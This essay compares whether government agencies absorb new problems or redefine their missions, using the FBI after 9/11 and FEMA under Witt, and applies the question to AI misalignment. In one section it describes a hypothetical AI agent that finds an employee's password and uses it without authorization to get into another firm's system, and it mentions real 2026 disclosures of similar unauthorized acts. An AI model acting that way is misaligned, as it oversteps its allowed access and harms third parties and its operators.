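# When government agencies change their missions for a new problem, and whether AI misalignment could make them do so

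## What it means for an agency to change its mission

A legislature or chief executive sets up a government agency to do one kind of public work, such as building dams, paying pensions or investigating crimes. When a new problem comes up later, the government usually gives it to an existing agency instead of starting a new one. That agency can treat the problem as more of its existing work, or it can change what it exists to do. The second is less common, and people who study agencies disagree about what causes it. Some credit a disaster, some a determined leader, and others hiring people from new professions or a legal mandate. Still others think old agencies hardly change at all, so a new problem needs a new agency.

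The question now also applies to artificial intelligence. AI systems now carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and they sometimes do things that neither their developers nor their users intended. Most of the agencies that might take on this problem were founded before it arose.

An agency's mission is what it exists to do. Grimes, Williams and Zhao's *Anchors Aweigh*, a paper on organizations of all kinds, describes a mission as specifying why an organization should exist and how it should act. Outsiders learn of it from a published mission statement or infer it from what the organization consistently does. For a government agency, the inference is usually more reliable. The mission shows in the agency's legal duties, what its staff do day to day, whom it employs and what it spends, as well as in its stated purpose. The political scientist James Q. Wilson emphasized the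 daily work, arguing in his book on US bureaucracy that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks (Wilson 1989). *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), an essay on the book in The Regulatory Review, says this culture is shaped most by the "operators", the front-line staff who do the basic work and pass on the accepted ways of doing it.

Absorption means fitting a new problem into an agency's existing tasks, staff and categories. Redefinition means a lasting change in an agency's tasks, staff and decisions, made for a new problem, that takes something away from the old work. An agency that receives extra money and opens an extra office has grown, but it hasn't redefined its mission if it still does all of its old work exactly as before.

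### Why absorption is the usual outcome

An agency can absorb a new problem into its existing mission without anyone deciding that it should. Staff have procedures for the kinds of case they know, and they sort a new case into the nearest kind. *Federal Environmental Restoration Initiatives*, a 2000 law review article by Glennon and Thorson on whether US water agencies could change, gives a military example from the Cuban missile crisis, when the Air Force flew its standard form of aerial reconnaissance over Cuba although the confrontation called for something else. Training has a similar effect, since engineers look for things to build. Budgets are tied to existing programs, and past spending on equipment makes it expensive to stop using it. Statutes give an agency power over certain categories, and a problem outside them gets attention only once someone has described it as belonging to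 one. An agency's supporters also help keep its mission in place. The article describes how the dam-building agencies, the congressional subcommittees that oversaw them and agricultural interest groups together shaped American rivers for decades, and each had reasons to keep the arrangement.

An agency's mission is hard to change for several reasons. The sociologist Philip Selznick observed that some organizations become "infused with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand", an idea that *Guardians of Public Value* (Boin, Fahy and 't Hart, 2020) applies to public bodies. Staff and outside backers prize such an organization for what it is, and it adapts largely to protect what they value in it. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Downs considered inertia "a rational response" to most proposals for change, because altering the behavior of a large organization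 takes so many resources. He also expected agencies to recruit people who already share their goals, leaving few insiders who would want different ones.

Wilson showed that agencies will resist even money and power when a new task clashes with their culture. davekasten, a policy consultant, retells several of the cases in a review of Wilson's book. Employees of the Social Security Administration had cheered longer opening hours that helped them serve pensioners, but when the agency also had to judge who was truly disabled, it missed deadlines and morale collapsed. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The FBI did not want funds for narcotics investigations because agents could not solve drug trafficking the way they solved a kidnapping. These cases are selected illustrations, not a sample, and Wilson doubted that a general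 theory of organizations was possible. Still, they count against the popular idea that agencies take whatever work they can get. Reluctant agencies may also accept the new work, as the Social Security Administration did with disability benefits.

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber offers a more exact mechanism, borrowed from the economics of delegation. A principal (here mainly Congress) gives several tasks to an agent (the agency) and rewards it for results. Two tasks are complements if effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. The agent will do too much of whatever is easy to measure and too little of any substitute that is hard to measure. Biber points out that this can happen even if the agency shares Congress's goals and no industry has captured it, so absorption does not require bad faith. He concedes that legislatures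 reward agencies much less precisely than firms reward employees, so the theory describes tendencies and does not predict what any one agency will do.

### Five tests of redefinition

An outsider can look in an agency's budgets, personnel records and decisions for evidence that its mission has changed. Five tests cover most of that evidence.

1. Daily tasks: front-line staff spend a good part of the week on work that they did not do before.
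2. Professions: the mix of occupations changes, and the newcomers work where the agency makes its decisions.
3. Money: funds move from the old work to the new. Extra money for the new work is not enough.
4. Promotion: people who made their careers in the new work reach senior posts.
5. Decisions: cases come out differently from how they would have come out before, at a cost to the old mission.

The decision test matters most, since an agency could pass the other four and still reach the same conclusions as always. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires guessing what the agency would otherwise have decided, and because a court can force a single surprising decision on an agency that has not changed. The other tests are easier to count but can also mislead. For instance, the share of engineers on staff falls if an agency hires contractors to do its engineering. No exact number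 of passed tests separates agencies that have redefined their missions from those that have not. The case for redefinition is strong when an agency passes most of the tests for several years, and stronger still if it continues to pass them after the people who started the change have left.

The list deliberately omits new names, units and mission statements because they appear under both absorption and redefinition, and so do little to show which is happening. Leaders can often produce a name or a statement in weeks, with almost no change to anyone's existing work, and the US Commerce Department's AI testing center is already on its third name. Grimes and colleagues distinguish symbolic from material efforts to manage how outsiders see an organization. One of their examples is Facebook, whose leaders announced a new mission statement amid public criticism of how the company had shared users'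 data. A new unit is somewhat better evidence, because it needs people and money, but its host agency can still exclude it from every important decision. Glennon and Thorson had to interpret such a label when they studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, the two great federal dam builders, which by the late 1990s were taking part in projects to restore rivers. They asked whether the projects marked a fundamental shift or business as usual under "a currently popular slogan".

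### An invented example: the dam builders and the fish

A hypothetical River Works Agency has 1,000 staff and $400 million a year. It builds dams and runs them for electricity and irrigation. The dams keep salmon from their spawning grounds, so the legislature adds a duty to protect fish and $20 million a year to pay for it. The table shows the agency before the new duty and two versions of it ten years later.

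| | Before the order | Ten years on: absorption | Ten years on: redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on new dams | $300m | $300m | $150m |
| Spending on running and repairing dams | $100m | $100m | $120m |
| Spending on fish | $0 | $20m | $150m |
| Total budget | $400m | $420m | $420m |
| Engineers | 700 | 710 | 480 |
| Biologists | 10 | 30 | 250 |
| Other staff | 290 | 300 | 310 |
| Total staff | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
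| Biologists among the 20 most senior managers | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Dams dropped to protect fish, out of 10 proposals in the past decade | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Electricity lost by releasing water for fish | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Under absorption, the engineers ask what they can build for fish. They settle on hatcheries and fish ladders, which are stepped channels that let fish swim past a dam. The contracts go to the firms that pour the concrete for the dams. Twenty new biologists review each design after the engineers have fixed the site and height. The agency renames itself the River Stewardship Agency, opens an Office of Fish Conservation and publishes the number of young salmon it releases each spring. None of this is fraud, and some fish benefit, but the legislature wanted rivers in which salmon could live and got a construction program. Biologists have gone from 1% of the staff to about 3%. All the money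 for fish is new funding, no biologist holds a top post, and no proposed dam has been canceled.

Under redefinition, the budget for new dams falls by half and four dams never get built. Biologists, now about a quarter of the staff, help choose sites for the rest. Dam operators spend much of the spring watching fish counts and releasing water that would otherwise have turned the turbines. Farmers and electricity customers lose out as a result, and some of them will reasonably think the agency has got worse. The tests can establish that the agency's mission changed, but not whether it should have.

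The absorption column is plausible. Glennon and Thorson describe how biologists and engineers put logs, boulders and concrete blocks into damaged streams to improve fish habitat, and cite research finding that the spring runoff usually destroyed the structures. In their account, restoring a stream means dealing with the cause of the damage, which might be timber cutting, a problem that a construction crew can't fix. Biber's theory also fits the invented agency well, because electricity and hatchery releases are easy to count, unlike wild salmon, and water released for fish generates no power.

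### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. A system has an aim, in this sense, if it keeps working toward some result, whether or not it has wishes or feelings.

Misalignment differs from both misuse and ordinary malfunction. Suppose a company assigns an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself) to repair some software, and it later emerges that the agent copied records from another firm. If an employee told the agent to steal them, this is misuse, because a person used the system for a harmful purpose. If a faulty component sent a routine request to the wrong machine, this is a malfunction. But suppose the agent lacked some data it needed, found a password in an employee's files and used it without authorization to get into the other firm's system. This is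 misalignment, because every part worked but the agent pursued the repair in a way that its developers and users had not intended. Real cases will be harder to classify, since vague instructions or careless training can leave it unclear what anyone intended.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Either loss of control or misalignment can occur without the other. The agent with the borrowed password is misaligned, but its operators have not lost control if they can switch it off and revoke its access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, name misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as two possible triggers for loss of control, and argue that malfunctions could still cause it even if the alignment problem were solved.

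There is no settled definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues compared many definitions and found wide differences. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes, among other things, a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which would cover many cases of mere misalignment. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale that runs from deviations that are fairly easy to contain, through damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, to human extinction. The definition above falls between the bill and the Singapore statement because it requires that people have lost reliable control but allows that they may get it back.

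Suppose a cybersecurity agency learns of the borrowed password. Such a case is plausible, since several AI companies disclosed unauthorized acts by their agents in 2026. The staff treat it as a computer break-in. They trace the route, have the firm change its passwords, warn others about the weakness and look for the attacker. These steps are worth taking, but they leave out why the system took the password, whether the same model is doing this in other companies, and whether something in its training encouraged it. A break-in file doesn't cover those questions, and the agency may employ nobody who could answer them. The questions are easier to overlook because "loss of control" in US cybersecurity documents already covers unauthorized access to personal information, as Stix and colleagues found. An agency could truthfully report that it deals with loss of control while using the term just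 as it did ten years ago.

Absorption is still sometimes the better choice. It is quick and uses powers the agency already has and knows how to use. A stolen password needs changing today whether a person or a program took it, and the victim would gain nothing by waiting for the agency to hire machine-learning researchers. Redefinition also leaves less for the people the old mission served, and Boin and colleagues warn of "mission creep", in which new tasks distract an organization from its original aims. If the new problem turns out to be small or brief, that loss brings little benefit. davekasten had long believed that a new threat calls for speed and therefore for existing capabilities, but came to doubt it after reading Wilson, because an agency may resist the new job however much money comes with it. The choice depends largely on whether the old remedy reaches the cause. Changing the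 password protects one firm, but if the behavior comes from the model, the next firm to run that model has the same problem.

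## The view that agencies change only after a disaster

People who hold this view argue that agencies tend to keep doing their old work, and that in ordinary times few people have both the power to change this and a reason to try. A disaster can supply the reason and weaken those who prefer the status quo. In *Spying Blind*, a book on why the CIA and FBI were unready for the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Zegart (2007) thinks dramatic breaks with the past often require such a shock. She lists some standard examples, including the Great Depression, which led to the New Deal, and the Second World War, which led to the CIA and the United Nations.

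The weak form of this view is that agencies rarely change their missions without a disaster, though many disasters change nothing. The strong form is that a big enough disaster will make them change. The FBI is a good test of both because it had about ten years of warnings before September 11 and has had a long time to change since.

### How a disaster could open the way

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of the process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which introduced the term "focusing event". Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, often years before there is demand for them. The politics stream contains whatever makes officials willing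 to act, such as an election result, pressure from interest groups or the national mood. Large changes become possible when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

Suppose engineers have long wanted yearly inspections of old bridges, but the legislature has never been interested in statistics on rust, and nobody wants to raise the money. Then a bridge collapses and kills forty people a month before an election. The legislature may now adopt the engineers' proposal, even though it is no better than before. If the engineers had nothing ready, lawmakers would probably take up some other proposal, since they have little time to wait for a new one. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a review and test of the theory, says the window lasts about as long as the public and the media pay attention to the disaster and the recovery.

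Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why policy might change in bursts. For long periods, a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups controls a subject and agrees on how to think about it, as the dam-building agencies and their allies did with American rivers. Policy barely changes because outsiders aren't paying attention. When outsiders start paying attention, they bring different ideas of what the subject is about, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. It only partly supports the disaster view, because a court ruling or a political shift can also end a period of stability.

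In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's rather loose idea of a focusing event so that researchers could count such events. He defined a focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or shows that harm could follow, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

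Birkland's comparison of oil spills with nuclear accidents suggests that a disaster's effect depends partly on the kind of harm it causes. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, television viewers could see the oil on birds and beaches. Environmental groups mobilized, and Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused much less visible damage. Opponents of nuclear power regarded it as a near catastrophe, while supporters could answer that the containment had held and that no one had been visibly injured. The accident therefore did less to mobilize people, although it did lead to changes at the nuclear regulator. The harm was also unclear in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted on outside computer systems without authorization.

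These theories are mainly about what legislatures notice and what laws they pass. An agency could carry on as before under a new law, and DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra funds to existing programs. Finding out whether a disaster has changed an agency's mission requires studying what happens inside the agency.

### The FBI before September 11

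In the 1990s the FBI mainly worked to solve crimes that had already happened. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran it from 1924 to 1972, had judged its field offices by their arrests and convictions. When the Cold War ended, the 56 offices still set their own priorities and ran their own cases. Preventing terrorism required nearly the opposite habits. Agents would have to share information they had always guarded for trial, look for patterns across cases, and count the absence of an attack as a success.

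Zegart collected twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001. Of their 514 recommendations, 340 concerned the intelligence agencies, including the FBI. By September 11, the government had fully carried out 35 of the 340 (10%), partly carried out 30 (9%), and carried out seven to an unknown extent. It had done nothing about the other 268 (79%).

To get these numbers, Zegart began with fourteen studies on a congressional list. She dropped seven that were classified, too late or about agencies outside the book's scope, and found five more through interviews and a directory of advisory bodies. The twelve reports contained 559 recommendations. Zegart removed 20 that proposed no concrete step or dealt narrowly with saving money, and 25 whose outcome she could not determine from three sources. For each of the others, she consulted at least two sources, using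 government documents and people who had worked on the studies or in the affected agencies. If the sources disagreed, she used the answer more favorable to the agencies.

That last rule probably makes the agencies look better than they were. But the count gives trivial and major recommendations the same weight, and several of the 35 successes only urged further study. One of the twelve reports came out just months before the attacks, leaving little time to act on it. There is also no normal rate to compare the ten percent with, and governments ignore a lot of what commissions recommend on many subjects. Some of the recommendations needed action from Congress or the president, so the figure describes the whole system and not the FBI in particular.

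The FBI's own attempt to change is better evidence. In 1998 Robert Bryant, its second-highest official, produced a strategic plan that put terrorism and espionage in the top tier of priorities and moved ordinary crimes against people and property to the bottom. The bureau set up a separate Counterterrorism Division in 1999. A year later the division's head, Dale Watson, began a program that graded every field office red, yellow or green on its ability to deal with terrorism.

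Little came of this. The FBI's counterterrorism spending stayed flat between 1998 and the attacks, and the number of agents on international terrorism cases fell. In 2001 only about 1,300 of its 21,000 employees, or 6%, were field agents working on terrorism. New agents spent 28 of their 680 hours of training on terrorism and counterintelligence combined. Analysts were supposed to connect information from different cases, but personnel rules kept them out of senior posts, and some offices had them answering phones and emptying the trash. Agents could search some case files for "flight" or for "schools" but not for "flight schools". In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools, but it never reached the top of the FBI.

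Senior insiders saw the problem and had a plan but could not get the organization to follow it, which fits the disaster view quite well. But the 1990s also had disasters. A truck bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people in 1993, and another killed 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995. After the 1993 bombing, according to an independent review that Zegart cites, field offices diverted counterterrorism resources to violent crime and drugs. The events of 1995 had more effect. The FBI opened new units and nearly doubled its overseas offices, but most agents kept their old jobs. A defender of the view has to say that these attacks were too small, which may be true but is easy to claim after the fact.

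The FBI's hiring of many analysts before September 11 also fits this view poorly. *How Security Agencies Control Change* (Roberts 2009) cites personnel data in which the bureau's "intelligence officers" rose from 224 in 1992 to 1,027 in 2000, a larger proportional increase than in the decade after the attacks. The hiring seems to have achieved little, perhaps because the bureau had no real use for the new analysts. An internal study in 2002 found two-thirds of its analysts unqualified for their jobs.

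### The FBI after September 11

Robert Mueller had been FBI director for a week when the attacks came. He soon wrote to the heads of the field offices that the bureau had "just one set of priorities: Stop the next attack." Within about six weeks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the FBI's surveillance powers and removed much of the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators. The FBI's budget grew from a little over $3 billion in 2001 to about $8 billion a decade later. The bureau became bigger and did more about terrorism, but the five tests give different results on how far its mission changed.

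Daily tasks changed the most. In 2011 Mueller estimated that about half of the FBI's 14,000 agents worked on national security, up from about 30% of 10,000 before the attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations* (2014) cites this estimate. It also reports that the number of joint task forces, in which FBI agents work on terrorism with other agencies and local police, grew from 26 in 1999 to more than 100 by 2014. Agents also took on work that did not involve solving a crime. In 2011, for instance, they interviewed over 800 Libyans living in the United States to find out whether American military action in Libya might provoke an attack. In 2006 the bureau began to evaluate the heads of field offices on how well they understood the threats in their area instead of on specific cases.

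It is less clear that the FBI took the money and staff for this from its old work. Mueller's percentages imply that national security went from about 3,000 agents to about 7,000, while criminal work had about 7,000 both times. The Justice Department's inspector general found almost 2,200 fewer agents on traditional crime in 2004 than in 2000, but by 2011 hiring had apparently made up the loss. These round numbers are weak evidence, but they suggest that Congress paid for most of the new mission with new money, so the FBI did not have to choose between the two for long.

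The mix of professions also changed, though slowly. The bureau had about 1,100 analysts in October 2001 and more than 3,000 in September 2011. Little of that growth came early. Personnel data that Roberts cites show 1,013 intelligence employees in fiscal 2001 and 1,164 in early 2004. The new analysts also had little say in decisions. In a 2005 Justice Department survey of more than 800 analysts, respondents spent on average only about half their time on analysis. In 2011 the analysts' association complained that the FBI still treated intelligence as an aid to law enforcement. The association lobbies for analysts and so is hardly neutral, but a Senate committee reached a similar conclusion that year in a bipartisan report on the FBI's inquiry into Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who carried out the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood. The committee blamed divisions between field offices and insufficient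 use of analysis.

The FBI fails on promotion, at least for the years Zegart studied. In 2005, 47 of the 56 field office heads still came from the Criminal Division. As late as 2007, the bureau reserved the top job in every field office for special agents, so no analyst could get it.

Decisions in many cases did change. The FBI had traditionally built a case until it could win a conviction. After 2001 the authorities often preferred to arrest a suspect early on whatever charge was available, such as immigration or driver's license fraud. Of 417 people indicted in terrorism cases in the first five years, only 143 faced specific terrorism charges. This worked against the old mission, because an early arrest can mean giving up a stronger prosecution. But some of the difference was only in labeling. Roberts notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress,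 found that prosecutors had wrongly classified three out of four "international terrorism" convictions in fiscal 2002. Prosecutors, not FBI agents, chose those labels, but relabeling ordinary cases is still a clear form of absorption.

Most outside reviewers were disappointed. In March 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction wrote that the FBI's transformation into an intelligence organization "is still in doubt". Two years later, Zegart thought the FBI had attempted the most ambitious changes of any intelligence agency, with perhaps the most disappointing results. She argued that the attacks left the causes of resistance in place: organizations hold on to their habits, politicians gain little from reforming them, and power in Washington is too divided to force reform. By 2014, the Congressional Research Service credited the FBI with a much more proactive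 approach to terrorism but still called its intelligence reforms a work in progress.

In Roberts's kinder interpretation, the FBI resisted remaking itself as a counterterrorism agency to the degree that politicians asked, with its long-term responsibilities in mind. Bank robberies, for example, would continue after politicians had turned to another problem. If this is right, part of what Zegart counts as failure was a judgment that the new problem might not always be the top priority.

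Washington's priorities did eventually change. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the administration's focus on immigration and violent crime had left the FBI's other priorities understaffed. Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026) reported that counterintelligence squads in many field offices were down to as little as half strength. These reports are about counterintelligence, or catching spies, and do not show that counterterrorism has shrunk. But counterintelligence belonged to the same national security side of the bureau that grew after 2001, and its decline shows how quickly a president and a director can move agents away again.

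The FBI partly redefined its mission. Within a decade the attacks had changed what a large share of agents worked on and how they handled some cases, far more than the reports and plans of the 1990s had. The attacks did much less to change who held authority. This supports the weak form of the disaster view and counts against the strong one, since it is hard to imagine a more powerful focusing event for a counterterrorism agency. The support for the weak form is limited, because this is only one agency and a new director, a new law and a lot of new money arrived at nearly the same time as the disaster. Bryant's failure suggests that Mueller could not have moved so many agents without the attacks, but a director who preferred to go on as before might not have moved them even after the attacks.

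### Why many disasters change little

DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to mobilize people and that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change. Windows tend to open as experience with a problem builds up, sometimes including that of neighboring places. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but don't often lead to new policy, partly because the issue is divisive and advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Defenders of the weak form can accept all of this and add that an event has more influence if it is sudden and severe and if people agree on what caused it. But they can't call an event "focusing" only once change has followed, because then no evidence could count against their view. Birkland's definition mostly avoids this problem, since an observer can check its conditions without waiting to see what the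 government does.

A disaster can also lead to the wrong response. In the early 1990s, the FBI was involved in deadly standoffs at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, and Waco, Texas. In Zegart's account, these disasters kept the bureau occupied with defending its reputation while the threat of terrorism grew. After September 11, the White House and Congress began with the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave law enforcement powers that earlier attempts had failed to secure. Giving the FBI powers it wanted was quicker than telling its agents to work differently, and it provoked less opposition.

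Kingdon's theory explains this rather well. A policy window closes quickly, so a finished proposal has an advantage whether or not it deals with the cause of the disaster. It therefore makes sense for people who want a better lesson drawn from a disaster to have a better proposal ready, but that isn't always enough. In November 2001 Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, gave the White House a plan to take three large intelligence agencies away from the Pentagon and put them under the director of central intelligence. President Bush had asked for the review that produced the plan months before the September 11 attacks. The secretary of defense opposed the plan, and it failed at once.

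The most serious objection is that researchers tend to choose memorable disasters, such as September 11 and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which people remember partly because so much changed afterward. Disasters that changed little get fewer books, as do agencies that changed quietly. Zegart first planned to compare how well agencies had adapted to the end of the Cold War, but she ran into difficulty, partly because officials told her that none had done particularly well. She then chose to examine September 11. Even the famous successes may have other explanations. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, improved after its poor response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, but it also got a new director.

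Counting every event in a field, large and small, deals with part of this problem. DeLeo and colleagues did so for infectious diseases from 1995 to 2020, comparing the number of cases in each outbreak with mentions in the Congressional Record and the New York Times. They found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, although it did not meet Birkland's definition because it was neither sudden nor limited to one area. By early 2021 it had not yet led to much learning that governments could apply to similar threats. But mentions measure attention, which at the FBI ran far ahead of changes in staffing and promotions. A fair test of the disaster view would compare the responsible agencies' budgets and personnel records before and after every disaster, including the forgotten ones. Without such a test, nobody can say what share of disasters change an agency's mission, though it is probably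 small.

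## The view that leaders can change an agency from the top

A disaster can create demand for change, but someone still has to move staff and money to new work. On this view, that person matters most. A skilled agency head with enough backing can redirect an agency even if its statute stays the same and powerful politicians object.

The political scientist Carpenter made the best-known historical argument of this kind in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He asked why the US Agriculture and Post Office departments started ambitious programs of their own in the early twentieth century while the Interior Department did not.

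### How a leader gains room to act

Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when it does what its own officials want and politicians let it, although they would prefer something else or nothing at all. Officials usually need years to earn this freedom. A bureau chief starts a small experimental program that bothers few people. If it works, the people it serves come to value it, and the bureau gains a reputation for work that no other part of government can do. The chief then recruits supporters who have little in common, such as scientists, women's clubs and merchants. By the time the chief asks for a bigger task, refusing would offend voters in both parties.

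The chief needs both the reputation and support from a mix of groups. If another agency could do the job as well, politicians could send the work there. If all the support comes from one party or industry, the agency has to keep that group happy. Carpenter adds that the reputation must rest on real ability.

One of his cases is Gifford Pinchot, who ran the forestry bureau in the Agriculture Department and wanted control of the national forest reserves, which then belonged to the Interior Department. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, denounced the idea and called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicized the bureau's work, got scientist friends to vouch for it, and won over groups as different as the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. Congress approved the transfer in 1905, with help from committee members who had voted with Cannon two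 years earlier. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not anticipated in the act.

The Interior Department had more money and legal power than Pinchot did. In 1902 Congress gave it over $100 million to develop dry western land. About ten years later, Congress put the projects under outside review because the Reclamation Service, which later became the dam-building Bureau of Reclamation, had squandered its funds.

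These leaders were mid-level bureau chiefs, not officials at the very top, as Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) points out in a summary of Carpenter's research. They could also wait years for results. Harvey Wiley, chief of the Agriculture Department's chemistry bureau, campaigned for twenty years before Congress passed a national food and drug law in 1906. And they were pursuing tasks they already wanted, so their success is weaker evidence of how an agency would respond to a problem its staff would prefer to avoid.

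An agency's autonomy is also hard to tell apart from its agreement with Congress. Carpenter credits postal officials with bringing free mail delivery to farms over the initial doubts of Congress. But the National Grange, a farmers' organization, had made this a legislative goal as early as the 1870s, according to a history by the Richmond Fed. In the mid-1890s, Congress voted money for a trial that the postmaster general declined to run. If members of Congress wanted rural delivery and left the details to the department, that was ordinary delegation. The two explanations can be distinguished only when Congress and the agency want different things, as they did over Pinchot's fees.

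### FEMA before 1993

Patrick Roberts (2004), in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, applied Carpenter's idea to the disaster agency FEMA. He used archives, newspaper editorials and interviews, including 23 with senior FEMA staff and other emergency managers.

President Carter created FEMA in 1979 from more than 100 disaster programs and the Pentagon's civil defense agency, which prepared the public for nuclear attack. The programs kept their own political appointees and supporters in Congress. The civil defense staff tended to have seniority.

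Louis Giuffrida, who became director of FEMA in 1981, was at least as determined as Pinchot. He wanted FEMA to be a national security agency, and a colleague recalled him picturing a "junior CIA or FBI". He claimed a role in protecting the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, and his deputy drafted a secret plan that would have put FEMA in control of the country during a national crisis. The attorney general objected to FEMA as an "emergency czar", and Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement. Roberts thinks FEMA lacked the money, people, expertise and influence for what he wanted. The FBI and the Pentagon also already did this work, so FEMA had nothing unique to offer.

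FEMA meanwhile handled hurricanes badly. It responded slowly to Hugo in 1989. Three days after Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992, the county's emergency director, Kate Hale, asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and put the transportation secretary in charge instead of FEMA's director.

Congress then commissioned several studies. The most influential came from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit research body. It found that about 38% of FEMA's staff and 27% of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund, went to national security emergencies. The academy raised the possibility of abolishing FEMA but recommended rebuilding it around an "all hazards" approach. This meant giving priority to skills that most disasters require, such as warning, evacuation and damage assessment,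 over separate programs for each kind of disaster. William Cumming, a lawyer at FEMA from its creation until 1999, thought that the security staff were an easy scapegoat and that FEMA simply had too little money and too few people for both jobs.

### Witt's reorganization

President Clinton chose James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, to lead FEMA in 1993. Witt read the academy's report and did much of what it recommended. He closed the directorate that ran the security programs and kept only a small liaison office. More than 100 defense and security staff got other duties, and nearly 40% of the employees with security clearances lost them. Witt also cut ten management posts for presidential appointees and brought in respected emergency managers as deputies. In 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act, and FEMA moved $146 million from the act's programs and $50 million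 in other defense-related money to natural disasters and all-hazards work.

FEMA began to act sooner. In the summer of 1993, it responded to floods in the Midwest with communications vehicles that it had previously reserved for national security. In August it sent twelve truckloads of supplies to North Carolina before Hurricane Emily arrived, whereas during Hurricane Andrew it had waited for the states to say what they needed. It also got payments to disaster victims faster.

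Witt depended more on politicians for support than Pinchot did. He met the chairs of the twenty committees with a stake in FEMA and telephoned every member of Congress from the nine flooded states. He asked Pete Stark, a congressman who had a bill to abolish the agency, to give him one year to fix it. He told the Senate that "disasters are political events," and FEMA let politicians take credit for quick relief. Pinchot's backers had given him some independence from politicians, but much of Witt's influence came from his closeness to one president, which made his changes faster and probably more fragile.

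It is less clear how much better FEMA performed. Roberts acknowledges that his main measure, the balance of favorable and unfavorable editorials, reflects appearance. He also thinks Witt was lucky that no catastrophic disaster struck in eight years. Federal disaster spending also rose, and research Roberts cites found that states important to the president's reelection got more disaster declarations. Some of FEMA's popularity therefore came from giving away more money. But extra money doesn't explain why FEMA began sending supplies before a storm instead of after a request.

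Witt took money and people away from the old work, as the FBI also did in the first years after September 11. However, natural disasters had been part of FEMA's job from the start, and Witt moved them from second place to first. In the 1990s, officials offered FEMA work on a newer problem, training local emergency crews for attacks with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. FEMA declined, and the Defense and Justice departments ran the training instead. A former civil defense official told Roberts that he had asked Witt twice and that Witt had refused. Witt said that he had asked the attorney general to transfer the Justice Department's office to FEMA, and that she had refused. Either way, FEMA was now popular enough to turn down work that White House staff and outside commissions wanted it to do. The strong reputation that helps a leader change an agency's mission can also help the agency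 resist the next change.

### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

In 2001 President George W. Bush made his campaign manager, Joe Allbaugh, director of FEMA. Allbaugh reopened a national preparedness office, mainly to train crews for terrorist attacks, and canceled Project Impact, which gave towns grants to make themselves more resistant to disasters. Almost immediately, an earthquake shook Seattle, one of the project's model communities. The mayor said on national television that the project was why the city had suffered so little damage, and Congress restored the money.

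The September 11 attacks brought much stronger pressure. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security on March 1, 2003, and political appointees ordered an entirely new national response plan with terrorism near the front. State and local officials disliked the 53-page draft, and the planners replaced it with an 11-page version that kept the all-hazards approach and added terrorism to it. In 2004, Roberts took this as evidence that FEMA's reputation had protected its mission.

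But the move also took away much of what had supported that reputation. FEMA's head reported to the department's secretary instead of the president, and staff needed approval from several layers of officials to change a policy. Most new money for emergency management was reserved for dealing with terrorism. According to a slide presentation from California State University, Long Beach, key staff resigned at headquarters and in the regions, taking much of the agency's institutional memory with them. Roberts warned that a major disaster would test what was left.

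Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed well over a thousand people. Many survivors waited days for food, water or a way out. Michael Brown, who had succeeded Allbaugh as head of FEMA, resigned two weeks after the storm.

The table applies the five tests to FEMA at each stage.

| Test | 1992 | 1993–2001 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
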